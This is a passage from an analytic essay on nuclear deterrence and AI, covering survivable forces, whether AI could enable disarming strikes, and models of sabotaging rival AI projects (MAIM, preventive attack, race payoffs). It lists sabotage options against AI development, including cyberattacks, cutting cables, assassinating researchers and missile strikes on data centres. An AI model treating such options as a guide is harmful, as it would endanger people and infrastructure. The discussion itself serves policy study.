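Nuclear crises also differ in kind, so ten of them can't be treated as repeated trials of the same thing. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that they follow different patterns depending on how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. A crisis in which both forces are secure is therefore weak evidence about one in which both are vulnerable. Reiter's count has a similar limit. It shows that few wars were pre-emptive, but judging the danger requires knowing how often governments attacked when both sides' forces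 were vulnerable and each believed that the other might be about to strike. There have been few such cases, and the attack of June 1967 may be one.

Fear of pre-emptive war may itself have kept such wars rare. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, analyses a model in which an incentive for either side to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of a conventional war. Leaders who know that a border clash could end in a nuclear first strike have a reason to avoid the clash. If the model is right, a quiet period between two rivals may mean they know that their forces create an incentive to strike first. A danger that makes leaders cautious does less harm than one they overlook, but it also makes the absence of war a poor measure of stability.

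Governments also did not leave their forces exposed for long. While Kennedy was in office, the United States was putting missiles in underground silos and submarines, and the Soviet Union was building a larger force. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's reports reflected the change, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*. In 1962 the subcommittee still expected the United States to remain in a superior position in a general war. In 1963 it found that a full nuclear exchange would cause very severe damage and high casualties in both countries, even if the United States launched first, and Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

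## Making forces secure, and whether AI could undo it

The stalemate of 1963 existed because neither side could expect to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2016) write that a disarming attack by either superpower had become impossible by the mid-1960s, because each had an enormous arsenal spread across varied missiles, submarines and aircraft. A government can make its force secure in several ways, each of which changes a different number in the calculation of how many weapons would survive an attack.

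### What each remedy changes

Hardening puts missiles in strong shelters, usually underground silos. It shrinks the lethal radius of an explosion, and so lowers the chance that one warhead destroys its target. Dispersal spreads the weapons over more sites, which leaves the attacker fewer warheads for each. Mobile weapons can move after the attacker locates them, and submarines hide so well that the attacker may never locate them. Redundant command provides several independent ways to send the order to fire, so that more of the surviving weapons can be used. Limits on accurate counterforce weapons leave the attacker fewer warheads that can destroy a protected target.

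The table applies each remedy separately to the same invented force of 100 missiles, with two at each of 50 sites. The enemy has 100 accurate warheads, each with a 70 per cent chance of destroying everything at a site, and orders reach 60 per cent of the surviving missiles.

| Change to the force | Missiles that survive | Survivors that receive the order |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Hardening cuts each warhead's chance of success to 35 per cent | 42 | 25 |
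| Dispersal puts one missile at each of 100 sites | 30 | 18 |
| Mobility puts 50 missiles on roads, where the enemy cannot find them | 50 | 30 |
| Concealment puts 40 missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find | 41 | 25 |
| Redundant command gets orders to 95 per cent of survivors | 9 | 9 |
| A treaty limits the enemy to 50 accurate warheads | 30 | 18 |
| Hardening, dispersal and redundant command together | 65 | 62 |

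Hardening, dispersal and redundant command are more effective together. Their separate effects sum to about 36 additional usable missiles, but adopting all three adds about 56. The benefit of redundant command grows with the number of missiles that survive an attack, so it is small when almost none do.

Every change in the table raises what the enemy would lose by striking first, and so raises the enemy's critical probability. A state can raise its own loss and critical probability in the same way by giving up some of its accurate warheads. Its rival then has less reason to fear an attack. Schelling gives a similar example, in which a side gains by becoming worse at surprise attack.

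Each remedy also has a weakness. A silo cannot move, so it protects a missile only until warheads become accurate enough to destroy it. Mobile missiles are easy to destroy once an enemy finds them. Command is a problem for every kind of force, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that decades of technological change have made command and communications systems especially vulnerable. A government might respond by letting more officers fire without orders from the capital, which would help retaliation get through but also raise the chance of an attack by mistake. Adding radio links would not raise that chance.

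### Protecting weapons before people

In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, Schelling used this reasoning to argue that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons first, even though the aim is to keep people alive. This ran against what most people meant by disarmament. A defence with an even chance of stopping a hydrogen bomb would be little comfort to people in Chicago. But a defence that ensured the survival of a large part of the missile force could guarantee the attacker a prohibitive loss, and so make an attack on Chicago less likely. Missiles are also easier to protect than a city because they can be moved, hidden or put underground.

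By the same logic, a weapon that can kill only civilians is defensive. It cannot destroy the enemy's missiles, so its owner gains nothing by using it first. A missile accurate enough to destroy a silo does tempt its owner to strike first. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, compared two retaliatory forces facing each other to an exchange of hostages, and said that "inhumane" weapons acquire virtue in such a standoff. The argument is right about the incentive to strike first, but if a war starts anyway, through an accident or a false alarm, these weapons kill the most people. A government that prefers them is therefore relying heavily on deterrence to work.

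Schelling thought the United States should search hard for a way to detect Soviet missile submarines, but should perhaps hope that none existed. It had to search because the Soviet Union might find a method first, and because the research would help American submarines hide. But if the United States did not intend to strike first, it lost little when Soviet submarines were safe, and the Soviet Union had less reason to fire early.

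He also preferred larger equal arsenals to small ones, for the reasons given earlier in his example of 200, 400 and 800 missiles. With few missiles on each side, a lead of two or three to one might let the stronger side strike with little fear of retaliation, but with many missiles it might need a lead of ten to one. With large arsenals, neither government would have to panic when it fell a little behind.

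Inspection was the hardest case. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Within a few years Schelling considered the idea obsolete, because missiles had cut the time between preparation and attack to hours or less. He also saw that inspectors who know where the missiles are can help an attacker aim. He recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised an extremely large share of the B-36 bombers on which American retaliation then depended. If something disables a force on one day in every hundred, an enemy who cannot tell which day has a 1 per cent chance of choosing it, but an enemy with inspectors at the bases can wait for it.

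Inspection can still be useful if it lets an honest government prove its honesty. In a crisis, both sides might badly want to show that their bombers were not on the way. Schelling therefore suggested giving any inspection system more people and equipment than its treaty required, so that the two governments could use the spare capacity in an emergency.

Schelling took seriously the objection that if neither side can disarm the other, an American threat to start a nuclear war on behalf of an ally becomes less believable. He answered that a threat of limited retaliation might become more believable, since the Soviet Union would be less likely to mistake a small attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it. His answer is reasonable, but it implies that secure forces may make limited wars, perhaps including limited nuclear wars, easier to start.

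### Many warheads on one missile

In arguing for larger arsenals, Schelling assumes that each missile carries one warhead, so that an attacker uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys its rival's. Putting several warheads on each missile can reverse this, as the earlier comparison of missile forces showed.

Suppose each side has 200 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must fire all 200 missiles to target every silo, which leaves it with none and its rival with 100. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can do the same damage with only 20 missiles and have 180 left. If it fires 80 missiles, it can aim four warheads at each silo, which leaves its rival with 12 or 13 missiles and the attacker with 120.

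An attacker destroys, on average, as many missiles as it fires when the number of warheads on each missile, multiplied by each warhead's chance of destroying its target, equals one. That takes two warheads per missile if the chance is 50 per cent, and just over one if it is 90 per cent. So it matters how arsenals grow. If both sides build more single-warhead missiles, they add targets as fast as warheads, whereas putting more warheads on existing missiles increases the number of warheads per target.

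The United States and Russia agreed to reverse this in 1993, when they signed START II. The treaty called for eliminating all intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It never took effect, and Russia withdrew in 2002. Submarines are a partial exception to the argument, because a missile that nobody can find is not a tempting target however many warheads it carries, but they would become the most tempting targets if an enemy learned to find them.

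### Whether silos and hiding places stay safe

Schelling thought that secure forces might not stay secure. He wrote that nature might have "planted mischievous secrets", so that both sides would keep finding ways to destroy retaliatory forces faster than they found ways to protect them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that something like this was happening, because more accurate weapons were defeating hardening, better sensors were making forces harder to hide, and arms cuts had weakened the protection that came from having many weapons.

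In their main calculation, Lieber and Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate as many as 200 silos. These figures come from their own summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*.

By the survival formula given earlier, aiming two of the 1985 warheads at each of 200 silos would leave about 166 silos intact, while using two of the later warheads on each would leave about two. To do as well with the 1985 warheads, an attacker would have needed 49 per silo, or about 9,800 in all. If we ignore reliability, raising a warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 9 to 90 per cent takes either a fivefold improvement in accuracy or an explosion about 120 times as powerful.

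The figure of two survivors assumes that warheads fail independently. If a guidance fault affected them all, many more silos would survive. But the improvement is so large that silos alone no longer seem a secure way to base missiles. Better accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads, which would kill fewer civilians. Lieber and Press regard this as an advantage if war comes, though it might also make a government more willing to consider a first strike.

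Lieber and Press's evidence on hidden forces is weaker than their evidence on silos. They note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. They add that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during periods of the Cold War. This shows that submarines can be vulnerable, but they give no figure comparable to the 90 per cent for silos. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the article offered no valid technical basis for doubting that American missile submarines would survive. The two sides may be closer than the title suggests, because Lieber and Press expected the most powerful states to keep survivable forces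 and weaker ones to struggle.

Lieber and Press recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Avoiding cuts fits Schelling's arithmetic. Better counterforce weapons, however, would reduce what the United States stood to lose by striking first, and its rivals would notice. Lieber and Press acknowledged that the result could be arms races and more dangerous ways of deploying weapons, but they thought the technology would advance whether or not the United States held back.

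### What a large AI lead might do

AI already helps with the search for hidden weapons. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Winter-Levy says that images and intercepted signals arrive faster than human analysts can process them, and he considers sorting them a proven use of AI. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites a February 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, which found that China was using AI to manage warships and evaluate threats, and in uncrewed systems for surveillance and strikes. These uses could help with parts of a disarming attack. But no government has publicly shown that it can find all of a rival's hidden weapons at once, and the claim that AI will make this possible is a forecast.

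Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes this forecast in detail. He lists six things an attacker must do: prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He argues that none of these is physically impossible, and that they have protected deterrence because doing them on the necessary scale has cost too much. A state far ahead in AI could automate most of the engineering and so afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that its rival could not match.

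The argument depends on how far costs would fall. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price dropped to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same, missile defence would make sense. But that is a hundredfold drop, and the article forecasts only a tenfold drop by the mid-2030s. The interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, and the other side could still add decoys for much less.

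Even a tenfold drop in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's evidence. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration takes 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenfold drop, spending on technicians, materials and components would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper too, since engineering and testing account for much of their price. That may be right, but it is a further assumption, which he makes without relying on better robots.

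Time is the other constraint. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to build such a capability after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, but thinks it could grow because governments may guard AI secrets more closely and better AI can speed up work on the next system. He also expects Russia to use freely available models some years behind the best, so a lagging state's costs would also fall, but later.

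Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are much more doubtful. They recorded their interview seven months before Pimpale's article appeared, but they cover most of the same ground. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government no longer exists.

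Defenders can also respond, often cheaply, by playing recorded submarine sounds underwater, building dummy launchers, hanging netting over roads or driving the real launchers faster. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports a related argument by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI may help deception more than detection. Pimpale replies, in effect, that the state with better AI will also be faster to find ways around these measures. Neither side has much evidence about who would win, but the attacker has to defeat the defender's measures everywhere at the same time.

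Suppose a rival has eight submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is 34 per cent. If the attacker's chance of destroying each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is still about 8 per cent, and Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success by Pimpale's estimate. They would stop about 24 warheads if each were fired at a different one.

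The attacker also cannot practise destroying every submarine, and if it tests its malware on the rival's real command network, the rival may think an attack has begun. It can run simulations, but they are only as accurate as its knowledge of systems that the rival keeps secret. An untested method might have a flaw that made it fail everywhere at once, which is worse than a few independent misses. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake everything on an AI system's assessment that it had found all of China's weapons.

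These points make a surprise attack in peacetime look very unattractive, but they are less reassuring in a crisis, when a government compares attacking with the risk of waiting. Even an attack that might fail can then give it a reason to strike first. Suppose that being struck first would cost 100 million lives, and that a first strike would have a 90% chance of working and costing 5 million lives, and a 10% chance of failing and costing 100 million. The critical probability would be only about 0.15.

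The state of the victim's forces matters as well. Pimpale considers an attack most feasible out of the blue, while mobile launchers are in their garrisons and few submarines are at sea. In a crisis the launchers disperse and more submarines sail. If this raised the expected loss from striking first to 70 million, the critical probability would be 0.7. The attack is therefore easiest when governments have least reason to fear one. But in the first days of a crisis, fear has risen and the launchers have not yet left. A government that understands this will send them out early, and its rival may see that as preparation to attack.

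Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that temporary windows of vulnerability could open if AI improved faster than states could adapt. This is most likely if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, though they expect physical limits and slow bureaucracies to matter even then. A rival can see thousands of new interceptors, but it may not see that an analyst's software has become much better at finding trucks in photographs. It would have to guess how exposed its own weapons were, and private doubts like this can make a peaceful outcome unravel.

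False alarms can also increase fear. A large lead by one side does not by itself create reciprocal fear, as the Berlin crisis showed, but the weaker side may protect itself in ways that make it more dangerous. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), an article about Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, suggests that states which fear AI attacks on their command systems may cut the number of steps needed to launch. Pimpale likewise expects such states to rely more on launch on warning. Either change raises the chance of an attack by mistake, which gives the leading state a new reason to fear its rival. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) similarly finds that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it seems to build AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

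States act on what they believe about their weapons, so all of this can happen before anyone has a working capability. Even if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right about the technology, it can still happen if governments don't believe them.

### Forces and treaties in 2026

The nuclear powers protect their forces in different ways, so a given breakthrough would not affect them equally. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on trucks, which Winter-Levy says would be politically impossible on American roads. Britain has only submarines, so a reliable way to find them would hurt it most. A reliable way to find trucks would threaten Russia and China but not the United States.

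China has been adding weapons quickly. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected its deployed arsenal to double from about 350 warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. France has nearly 300 warheads, according to a SIPRI figure in Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026). In March 2026 President Macron said France would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Secrecy about numbers makes it harder for an attacker to be sure it has destroyed every weapon, but it also leaves rivals to imagine the worst.

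American plans for missile defence, by contrast, could make rivals' retaliation less certain. The planned system, Golden Dome, would include interceptors in space. Winter-Levy says a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Russia and China may still feel threatened, because even a limited defence could stop most of a weakened retaliation, as in the earlier example with 80 interceptors.

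These changes coincide with the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, which expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year. Such inspections suit Schelling's problem fairly well, since an inspector can check a base without learning where a submarine will be next week. But the pandemic halted them in 2020, and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further.

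Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for a year if the United States did the same, but by Moscow's account Washington never replied. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that talks on a replacement treaty had not begun by the end of September. The Trump administration wants to include China, which has a much smaller arsenal and has been reluctant to join. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but agreeing on that principle does not protect any missiles from attack.

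The end of the limits need not make a first strike more attractive, since a first strike would be harder if both countries added single-warhead missiles. But either country is now free to put extra warheads on its missiles in silos, and without inspections each has to rely on its own intelligence to count the other's.

A new treaty could in principle also cap satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that a state with a large AI lead would sign one, since only its rival would gain. Going by Schelling's models, the leader might gain too, because a rival that no longer feared losing its weapons could wait before responding to an alarm. If the leader won't sign, the lagging state can build more weapons, though this may get more expensive, or try to slow its rival's AI development before the lead becomes too large.

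## AI projects as vulnerable targets

Wohlstetter's attacker bombs airfields because the aircraft on them could hit back. The buildings where companies train AI systems have no such ability, at least for now. A lagging state that attacked them to slow its rival's AI development would do so because of what they might produce.

### What there is to destroy

An AI project needs chips, electricity, skilled people and weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a system behaves. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings that cannot move and are hard to hide. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), describes this computing power as very centralised at present and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. He lists ways China might sabotage American AI development. It could launch cyberattacks, hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and damage grid connections,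 assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles at data centres. The most extreme option on his list is a few nuclear explosions high above the country, which would wreck power grids and electronics over a huge area and set AI development back by years. Delaney thinks the more severe steps are much less likely than the mild ones.

Unlike any of the weapons Wohlstetter surveyed, an AI model's weights can be copied for almost nothing. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy, it has a 59 per cent chance of destroying all of them when there are five and only a 12 per cent chance when there are 20. But spies can also steal copies. If each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 10 per cent with five copies and 33 per cent with 20. An owner who fears theft will keep few copies, which makes the project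 easier to destroy.

A copy of a model's weights is also of little use without chips to run it. Delaney points out that even if China stole the best American models, its shortage of computing power might keep it from competing. A country that had lost its data centres would face the same problem with its own saved weights. The closest equivalent to a secure force would therefore be hidden copies and enough scattered computing power to run and improve them.

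### Striking before it is too late

A state might attack early because it expects to lose the ability to deter its rival later. Such an attack would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. If superintelligence let the rival find other states' submarines and stop their missiles, those states could no longer protect themselves by threatening retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence makes sense only if it gives a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, and that these same assumptions give the other side a strong reason to go to war to stop it.

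A state has more reason to attack a rival's AI project if the attack is likely to work. Suppose a state sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival's project will end its independence, and counts that loss as 100, the same as a nuclear war. Sabotage would cut the chance to 10 per cent, but it would bring ordinary retaliation, a loss of 5, and might set off a nuclear war. Waiting has an expected loss of 30. Attacking has an expected loss of 15 if there is no nuclear war and 100 if there is, so attacking is better if the chance of nuclear war is below about 18 per cent. If sabotage would cut the danger only to 25 per cent, attacking is never better.

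In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that shape this decision. They consider attacks meant to secure the advantages of AI for the attacker as well as attacks meant to deny them to a rival. They rate preventive war as much less likely than most writers on the subject do. The likelihood depends heavily on what leaders believe, because a leader who expects AI to overturn the balance of power has a motive to attack that a sceptic lacks, even if that expectation is wrong.

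Part of the nuclear argument also applies to AI projects. A vulnerable project gives rivals a reason to attack, and they are under more pressure to act if the opportunity will soon disappear. Rivals' private doubts about each other may be worse than in the nuclear case, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

An attack on a data centre, unlike a nuclear first strike, leaves the victim's missiles and submarines intact. Reassurance is also less useful. It can be enough for Schelling's armed man and burglar, who each fear that the other will shoot first, but a state that fears its rival's future power gains little from knowing that the rival means no harm this year. Its problem is closer to the one Fearon and Powell describe, in which a state cannot credibly commit to not using its power later.

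### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this vulnerability could keep the peace. They reasoned that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence threatens its rivals because it can dominate them if it succeeds and will endanger everyone if it loses control of the system. Rivals will therefore sabotage such a project, and a government that expects this has little reason to start one. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

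"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage was relatively easy. A rival could secretly degrade a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on the project, or bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, later said that such a response should be triggered by, for example, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no humans involved. He expected that process to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

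The three expected restraint partly because a government would be spending enormous sums on a project that its rivals would cripple before it was finished. They also wanted states to make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, so that a government could back down after a mild attack and avoid a severe one. And they thought the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects.

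### Does peace need vulnerable projects or secure ones?

MAIM requires AI projects to be vulnerable to a rival's sabotage. Wohlstetter could accept this while still insisting that forces survive attack, if AI projects are read as taking the place of cities in Schelling's exchange of hostages. In that exchange, cities stay exposed and the weapons that threaten them stay safe. Under MAIM, each side must likewise secure its ability to carry out sabotage, as well as its nuclear forces, which limit how far the victim will go in reply.

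The comparison between AI projects and cities held hostage has two weaknesses. First, a state gains no military advantage by destroying a city full of civilians, but it gains time by damaging a rival's AI project. It is therefore tempted to cheat even if the rival is keeping to the rules. Second, when AI projects become part of a country's forces, a state may need its best AI systems to attack foreign networks and defend its own. A rival that cripples those systems first may also escape sabotage in return. Wohlstetter's warning about vulnerable weapons then applies in full, because the data centre is a weapon as well as a hostage.

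Vulnerability also gives the project's owner a reason to hurry. In an invented example, a project that spends an extra six months on safety has a 90 per cent chance of producing a system its owner can control, and one that rushes has a 70 per cent chance. The owner values success at 100, loss of control at −100 and a wrecked project at 0. With no threat of attack, the expected value of taking the extra time is 80 and that of rushing is 40. But if the owner puts the chance of sabotage during those extra months above 50 per cent, and thinks that rushing would avoid it, rushing becomes the better choice, and a threat meant to restrain the project makes it more dangerous.

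Hidden copies and spare data centres could let the project recover from sabotage. If sabotage then left the owner with 50 instead of 0, care would always be worth more than 40, and the owner would have no reason to rush. But the rival could no longer stop the project, and the whole purpose of MAIM is to ensure that it can. A government has to decide whether it is more worried about a project that nobody can stop or about an owner who rushes because it expects sabotage.

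In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks.) They want the United States to make its AI industry better able to withstand attack and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can survive the transition to AGI whoever is ahead. Their preference for resilience is much closer to Wohlstetter's thinking than MAIM is.

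Delaney shows that the two policies conflict directly. He suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres built in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, but not the strictest level of cybersecurity, which would make foreign spying and cyberattacks harder. Someone who prefers an American race should want hardened data centres and training spread over many sites.

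### Would sabotage stop a project?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, compares MAIM with the usual conditions for deterrence. He identifies the lack of a workable red line as MAIM's main failing. Rivals must be able to see when a state crosses the line, and the state must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing it. But AI research becomes automated gradually, so there may be no day on which a project obviously goes too far. A model trained to write ordinary software may also turn out to be good at AI research. Even developers cannot predict how capable a model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training it.

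Inspections would help, but Abecassis thinks the argument for them is circular. States would have to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, and they would need inspections to know when sabotage was justified.

He also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something damages it. Malware that destroys equipment has a poor record of reaching all its targets. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

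Slowing both sides equally does not help the one behind. If the leader needs 12 months to reach superintelligence and its rival needs 19, the leader is seven months ahead. If sabotage cuts each side's speed by a third, they need 18 and 28.5 months, and the gap grows to 10.5 months. To close the gap, a lagging state has to do more damage than it suffers.

A rival may then turn to punishment and attack things that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis considers this far more dangerous than a threat confined to the project. He would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which a rival can see. This would make deterrence easier to enforce, but it would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

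Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also considered MAIM destabilising in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats two of their reasons, that an attacker might have to hit hundreds of targets and that it would have no clear threshold for when to begin. If there were 300 targets and each attack had a 95 per cent chance of success, about 15 would survive. Whether 15 data centres could finish the work depends on their size, which the attacker may not know. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats.

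Delaney estimates the chance that Chinese attacks would make the United States back down if it led in AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of success for China. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance of a dangerous confrontation, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is not far below the chance of success. Delaney's numbers are personal judgements, and raising or lowering all three by ten points would change the 25 per cent to 39 or 15.

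His reasons for doubt are mostly about China's decisions. Influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might be taken by surprise. It might also expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American work, and see no need to attack. Nor might it attack if progress is very fast, which would leave it no time to respond, or very slow, which might never give the United States a decisive lead.

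Delaney answers some of the objections about red lines himself. NATO has not told Russia exactly what an aircraft must do before a member country shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if no member ever fired. A state could also show its limits by starting with small attacks. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reject the suggestion that governments will lack the foresight to act. They expect national security officials to understand the stakes, and they expect even a state's allies to worry if it let AI systems design their successors with little supervision.

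The critics of MAIM make the stronger argument about how much sabotage can achieve. But a frightened government may value delay highly, so there may still be reason to expect attacks even if the critics are right that MAIM would not keep the peace.

### When a prize justifies a strike

The finance scholar David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, compares a nuclear standoff with a race to deploy AGI. In the nuclear case, a state that strikes first has a probability p of destroying the enemy's weapons and winning a prize V. Otherwise it suffers damage D from retaliation. The attack costs I in either case, and waiting is worth 0. Striking breaks even when pV − (1 − p)D − I = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

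V = (I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p.

The table gives this threshold when the attack itself costs nothing.

| Chance that the first strike succeeds | Prize needed if retaliation costs 100 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 1,000 |
|:---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 |

This agrees with Wohlstetter. More destructive retaliation raises the size of the prize needed to justify a first strike, but a vulnerable force lowers it. If a strike has a 99 per cent chance of success, it is worthwhile for a prize worth about a hundredth of the damage retaliation could do.

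The formula assumes that waiting is safe, however, so it leaves out the fear of being struck. If a state that waits has a 10 per cent chance of being struck and losing 100, waiting is worth −10. With p at 0.9 and D at 100, the threshold then drops from 11 to zero, meaning the state would break even by striking for no prize. Schelling studied this situation.

In the AI race, the players choose when to deploy a system, and neither attacks the other. Tan uses π for the chance that the system stays under control. If it does, the first to deploy wins V and the other gets nothing; otherwise both suffer a catastrophe, D. A state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and a state whose rival deploys first expects −(1 − π)D. The term (1 − π)D appears in both expressions and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ π, however large D is.

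With π at 0.9, D at 100 and I at 1, deploying is better for a state than letting its rival deploy if the prize is above 1.1. For a prize of 5, deploying has an expected value of −6.5, while letting the rival deploy is worth −10. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, which is worth 0. Deploying is better than that only if the prize is above 12.2. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the suicide region. If D rises to 1,000, the lower end of the region stays at 1.1 and the upper end rises to 112, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

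The danger grows when each side trusts its own caution more than its rival's. If each thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's has only an 80 per cent chance, each would rather deploy than let the rival do so, even if there were no prize for deploying first. A government that thought this way might also prefer to sabotage its rival's project.

Tan's upper threshold for AI has the same form as his nuclear one. The two cases differ only because he assumes that a nuclear rival is certain to hold back if the other side does, while an AI rival is certain to deploy. If he swapped these assumptions, the nuclear case would look desperate and the AI race much calmer.

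In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states that choose between racing and pausing, and find that a high enough cost of losing control can make a pause self-interested. A simplified calculation with the 15 per cent risk they attach to racing shows why. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and, if both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins unless there is a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the cost of catastrophe. Pausing is therefore better if C is more than about 2.3. If the rival is racing anyway, the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the state does, so it should race, as Tan says.

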